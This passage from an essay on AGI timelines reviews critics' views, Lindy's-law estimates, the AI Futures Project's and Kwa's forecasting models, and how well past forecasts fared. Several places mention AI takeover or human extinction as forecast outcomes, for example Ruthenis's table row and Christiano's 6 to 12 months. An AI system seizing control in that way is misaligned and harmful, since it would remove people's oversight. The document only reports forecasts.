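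Alpöge's other announcement that day also depended on a checker. He and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had found a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, than the one OpenAI released in September. Buckmaster recalled that the first model-written proof Alpöge sent him during their work on related equations was the most horrendous he had ever read, but they verified it in Lean. In a field without a tool like Lean, a reader would probably have given up on the proof.

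*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. People can test training methods too, though this costs far more than checking a proof. In other kinds of work, even experts may disagree for years about whether an idea was good. We can infer little from the proof about how well a model can choose a worthwhile question, run an organisation or write a consistent novel.

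Rubinstein's attempt to explain the proof shows how much work remains even in mathematics. His 265-page draft, written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, and relies on the Lean version for the rest. Although the proof is certain, people are still working out why it works.

Byrnes has suggested tests that would go further. One is to spend a year inventing a strange programming language, keep it off the internet, and see whether a model can use it as well as its inventor. Another is a thought experiment about whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data, would build up science as people did. In a practical version, researchers could give models and people the same unfamiliar field to learn for a few months and compare how fast each improves.

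Byrnes also revised his position, though before the proof, in the February 2026 interview. He withdrew the word "plateau" because language models keep improving, just as chess programs keep improving at chess. He admitted that the language models' abilities would probably have surprised him. He still expects that they will never match people at some things, above all building up new knowledge without limit.

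### A later start and a larger jump

These critics agree that language models are incomplete, but their views lead to very different kinds of future:

| Critic | What is missing | When AGI might come | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning method | 5 to 25 years from June 2025 | Superintelligence within two years of the first impressive results |
| Ruthenis | A few insights | 5 to 15 years from March 2025 | Human extinction within a year, by default |
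| Patel | Learning on the job | 10 to 20 years from December 2025 | Copies that can pool what each has learned |
| Sotala | Better generalisation | Unlikely within a few years without a breakthrough | No forecast |

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and denies that this puts AGI far off. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *x* years is *x*/(*a* + *x*). The first two columns of results below are Alexander's, and the last follows from the same formula:

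| Size of the missing breakthrough | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

So even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough should take the possibility of AGI by about 2030 seriously. But the same rule also gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will last until the 2050s or later, and its estimates depend on which past advance one chooses. If the missing breakthrough is only as big as reasoning training, which is two years old, the rule gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within two years. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast.

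He also argues that a new method would continue the old trend. Companies have little reason to risk an untried method while larger language models keep getting better. If larger models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress would resume where it had left off, at about the same rate.

The record supports the first half of this better than the second. Reasoning training arrived while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled, so there was no long gap. But the best reasoning models then improved more than twice as fast as models without reasoning, so progress did not stay on the old trend. Alexander's account of computing power also suggests a faster rise. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and he notes that they have now done so. If a new method worked well, companies could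 try it at full scale almost immediately.

This effect would be larger if the method were discovered later. If the largest training run grows about 150-fold by 2030, to the size Epoch AI thought feasible, a method discovered then could use that much more compute from the start. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, that would add another 2.6 standard deviations. This assumes that the people who found the method had access to the largest data centres, or that the companies that own them could copy it quickly.

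## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good have such forecasts been?

Critics who think language models are incomplete mostly put AGI between 2030 and 2050. Other published dates run from 2027 to 2116, but many are for different events. AI could take over all the programming at an AI company years before it could do every office job, so a date for the first is a poor guide to the second. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the first AI with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth.

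The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its events more carefully than most. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes four that matter here:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire programming staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
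| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks |

The third is the closest to AGI, though it sets a higher standard. In November 2026 the group's forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a similar milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in the 21st century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May 2026 and published the results in June, before AI's most famous mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic.

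The word "every" explains some of the gap. If there were 100 such occupations, and AI independently had a 95% chance of mastering each by 2035, it would have less than a 1% chance of mastering them all. The real effect is smaller because the chances are closely linked, since one better model helps with many jobs. The panel also required AI to outperform only nine in ten professionals, whereas the AI Futures Project requires it to match top experts. So most of this 20-year gap is probably real disagreement.

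Rewording a question can also move forecasts by decades, even when the question's meaning changes little. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

### Turning time horizons into a date

The AI Futures model of December 2025 starts from METR's time horizons. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, then works out when models will reach it. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures forecaster, thought the horizon was doubling every four months. He also cut his guess for the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

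The 80% horizon reached three hours that month. Getting from there to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings, and getting to three years takes 11. The date then depends on whether later doublings take as long as the first:

| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon reached | Three-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| The same time | Mid-2029 | December 2029 |
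| 10% more time than the last | Early 2031 | Mid-2032 |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The model's developers consider something like this reasonable because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and a finite horizon can't describe such a system. Critics reply that a steady exponential has so far fit the measured horizons better.

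The full model measures the difficulty of each doubling in effective compute rather than months. It calculates how quickly effective compute rises from the forecast growth of compute and research staff and the help that AI gives to research. It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values. Compute and staff will probably grow more slowly from about 2030, so any remaining doublings take much longer, which makes the model even more sensitive than the table suggests. When one critic set every doubling to need the same increase in effective compute, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved to 2042. Thomas Kwa of METR found that this setting alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

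After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Progress keeps speeding up only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In some simulations, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months, while in others the process stalls until more compute is available. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, put the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

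In August 2026 the group switched its main method from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version of the new method, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

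The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than the horizon it would have, but present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift was 1.04, and starting from that value would delay the forecast date by about two years.

### How the dates moved

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described AI taking over AI research during 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later. In December 2025 the new model pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years. Most of that change came from rethinking how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and new evidence mattered less. The dates then moved closer again, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026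 Timelines Update* (2026) and later posts record:

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The last two rows are for a harder event than the first two, so the forecasts shifted by more than the difference between the dates. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if a government limits AI, the event could happen much later than forecast without proving the forecast wrong.

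METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
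| Extend the growing uplift from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff, so an error in either would move several dates together. The last method is the least convincing. The model had given a very low probability to such a large speed-up, which suggests that the model was wrong in some way, and selecting the few futures that match the speed-up doesn't correct the fault. When the forecasters also required a match with the smaller speed-up estimated for May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

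Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. METR's report on AI research contains no evidence that an AI that excels at this work could soon become an expert in everything else. That might require data from fields where it is slow to collect. People who expect AGI to take decades often disagree with the AI Futures Project about this step from AI research to other fields.

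Tadepalli also doubts that AI has multiplied researchers' output as much as Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. This follows if a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because a sevenfold speed-up would then raise output as much as having 49 times as many researchers. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so that figure leaves out the help researchers would still get from GPT-5.2.

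Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Patel, who a year earlier had expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once argued for a gradual rise in capabilities, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These changes show how much weight informed people gave to METR's report, but they don't independently confirm it.

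### A model with eight parameters

Kwa wanted a forecast that did not depend on time horizons. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and the one he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. It has two equations:

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup> *C*<sup>ζ</sup> *S*<sup>1−β</sup>

*f* = σ(*v*(log(*CS*) − log *E*))

*S* is software efficiency, *S*′ is how fast it rises, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their effort on each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

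In the second equation, *CS* is effective compute and *E* is the amount of it at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for test scores. The number *v* determines how much automation each gain in effective compute brings. Kwa estimates that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2.

To see what this range means, suppose AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026. Kwa has compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold. If that pace simply continued, AI would reach 99% at these dates:

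| 1/*v* | Increase in effective compute needed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | Early 2029 |
| 3 | 8 million-fold | Early 2032 |
| 4.2 | 4 billion-fold | Late 2034 |

Kwa's full calculation also accounts for research speeding up as automation rises, and for compute and staff growing more slowly after 2029. Its median date is in 2032. Slow automation or a high β delays that date most, and Kwa thinks both would be needed to push it past 2036. The split between labour and compute matters little because both grow quickly.

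Kwa assumed that AI never automates the last few tasks and that progress on one task can't make up for slow work on another. He also left out research taste as a separate skill that could become superhuman. These choices favour later dates, so the model's date for AI research may be too late. But the event it forecasts is still narrower than AGI, and Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses. He doubts that anyone could test it on earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025.

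### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18. Some of the misses were large:

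| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
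| AI solves an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had been more bullish than most other members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. The miss on revenue was smaller, with the result coming at least five months early, compared with more than three years early for FrontierMath. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

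He blames two habits for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new. He also assumed that if a benchmark score had risen from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 12% would continue the trend, when the equivalent rise on a logarithmic scale is from 10% to 20%.

Because of the first habit, the rows of the table partly repeat the same mistake. Anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have guessed too low on nearly everything. The scoring also covers a period when progress sped up, and those forecasters might score much better over a slow period.

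Some forecasters did well even then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on three other tests, but 20 points too low on a hacking test. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, forecasting in August 2025, expected by the end of 2026. So the large miss came from particular forecasters, not from a test that was impossible to predict.

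Famous predictions often err in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Five is a tiny sample, though, and the site chooses the most publicized claims, which are likely to be extreme. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be settled too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged it unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

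*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, though not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the takeover of AI research would begin in late 2027. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

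Forecasters of every kind tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could contain the answer.

### From test scores to AGI

There is a reasonable case that the panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 are also too late, because people who underestimate the pace of progress tend to put every milestone too late. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and progress in original mathematics as well as benchmark scores, so developers training models for the tests can't fully explain the errors.

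Older forecasts of AGI itself have also moved earlier. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median date of 2050. Davidson's later model gave 2040, and with newer figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. But these revisions show only that the inputs grew faster than expected. Nobody has yet been able to check whether the assumed amount of compute is enough for AGI.

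Someone can also predict every benchmark correctly and still expect AGI too early or too late. Epoch AI notes that long timelines can come from doubting that benchmarks represent real work. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, and models have long been able to complete, often successfully, benchmark tasks that take people over an hour, yet people still write emails. Much of the work is knowing the people and the situation, which is hard to separate from the writing.

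Even within software, AI ability varies greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected only a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's. Horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly chosen ones. A forecast of AGI also has to cover work that is harder to check than either.

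Forecasters were most accurate about the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. This could mean that AI is still far from doing most jobs, or that employers are slow to use what models can already do, and these explanations imply very different dates for AGI. Accurate predictions of test scores are therefore decent evidence about the pace of AI research, where much of the work is programming and experiments, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do nearly all mental work.

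### Steady gains, acceleration or a jump

The forecasts also differ in how far they accept Slocum's claims:

| Forecast | Are more compute and ordinary improvements enough? | How the gains arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa: 99% of AI research in 2032 | Yes, for AI research | Steadily, with research speeding up as AI does more of it |
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Yes | By acceleration |
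| Cotra, November 2026: superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds | Yes | By acceleration |
| Greenblatt, August 2025: full automation of AI research before 2028 | Probably not that soon | Mostly by a jump |
| Byrnes: AGI between 2030 and 2050 | No | By a jump |

The simplest extrapolations also assume steady gains, and Aschenbrenner's count mostly relies on them too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives an extrapolation based on revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians don't fit in any row, because panel members can reach the same date for different reasons.

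Kwa and the AI Futures Project both build Slocum's third claim into their equations by assuming that some amount of effective compute is enough. They also assume that researchers will keep finding improvements, which is a mild form of the claim that the paradigm is under-explored. Neither forecasting model represents a particular fault or its repair. If someone found a change that made AI systems much better at once, it would appear in the forecasting models only afterwards, as a break in the trend.

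Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough of that kind. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project reached a similar date through acceleration alone. Forecasters who still expect a jump have no trend to extrapolate, so they can only account for it by widening their range of dates. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2085.
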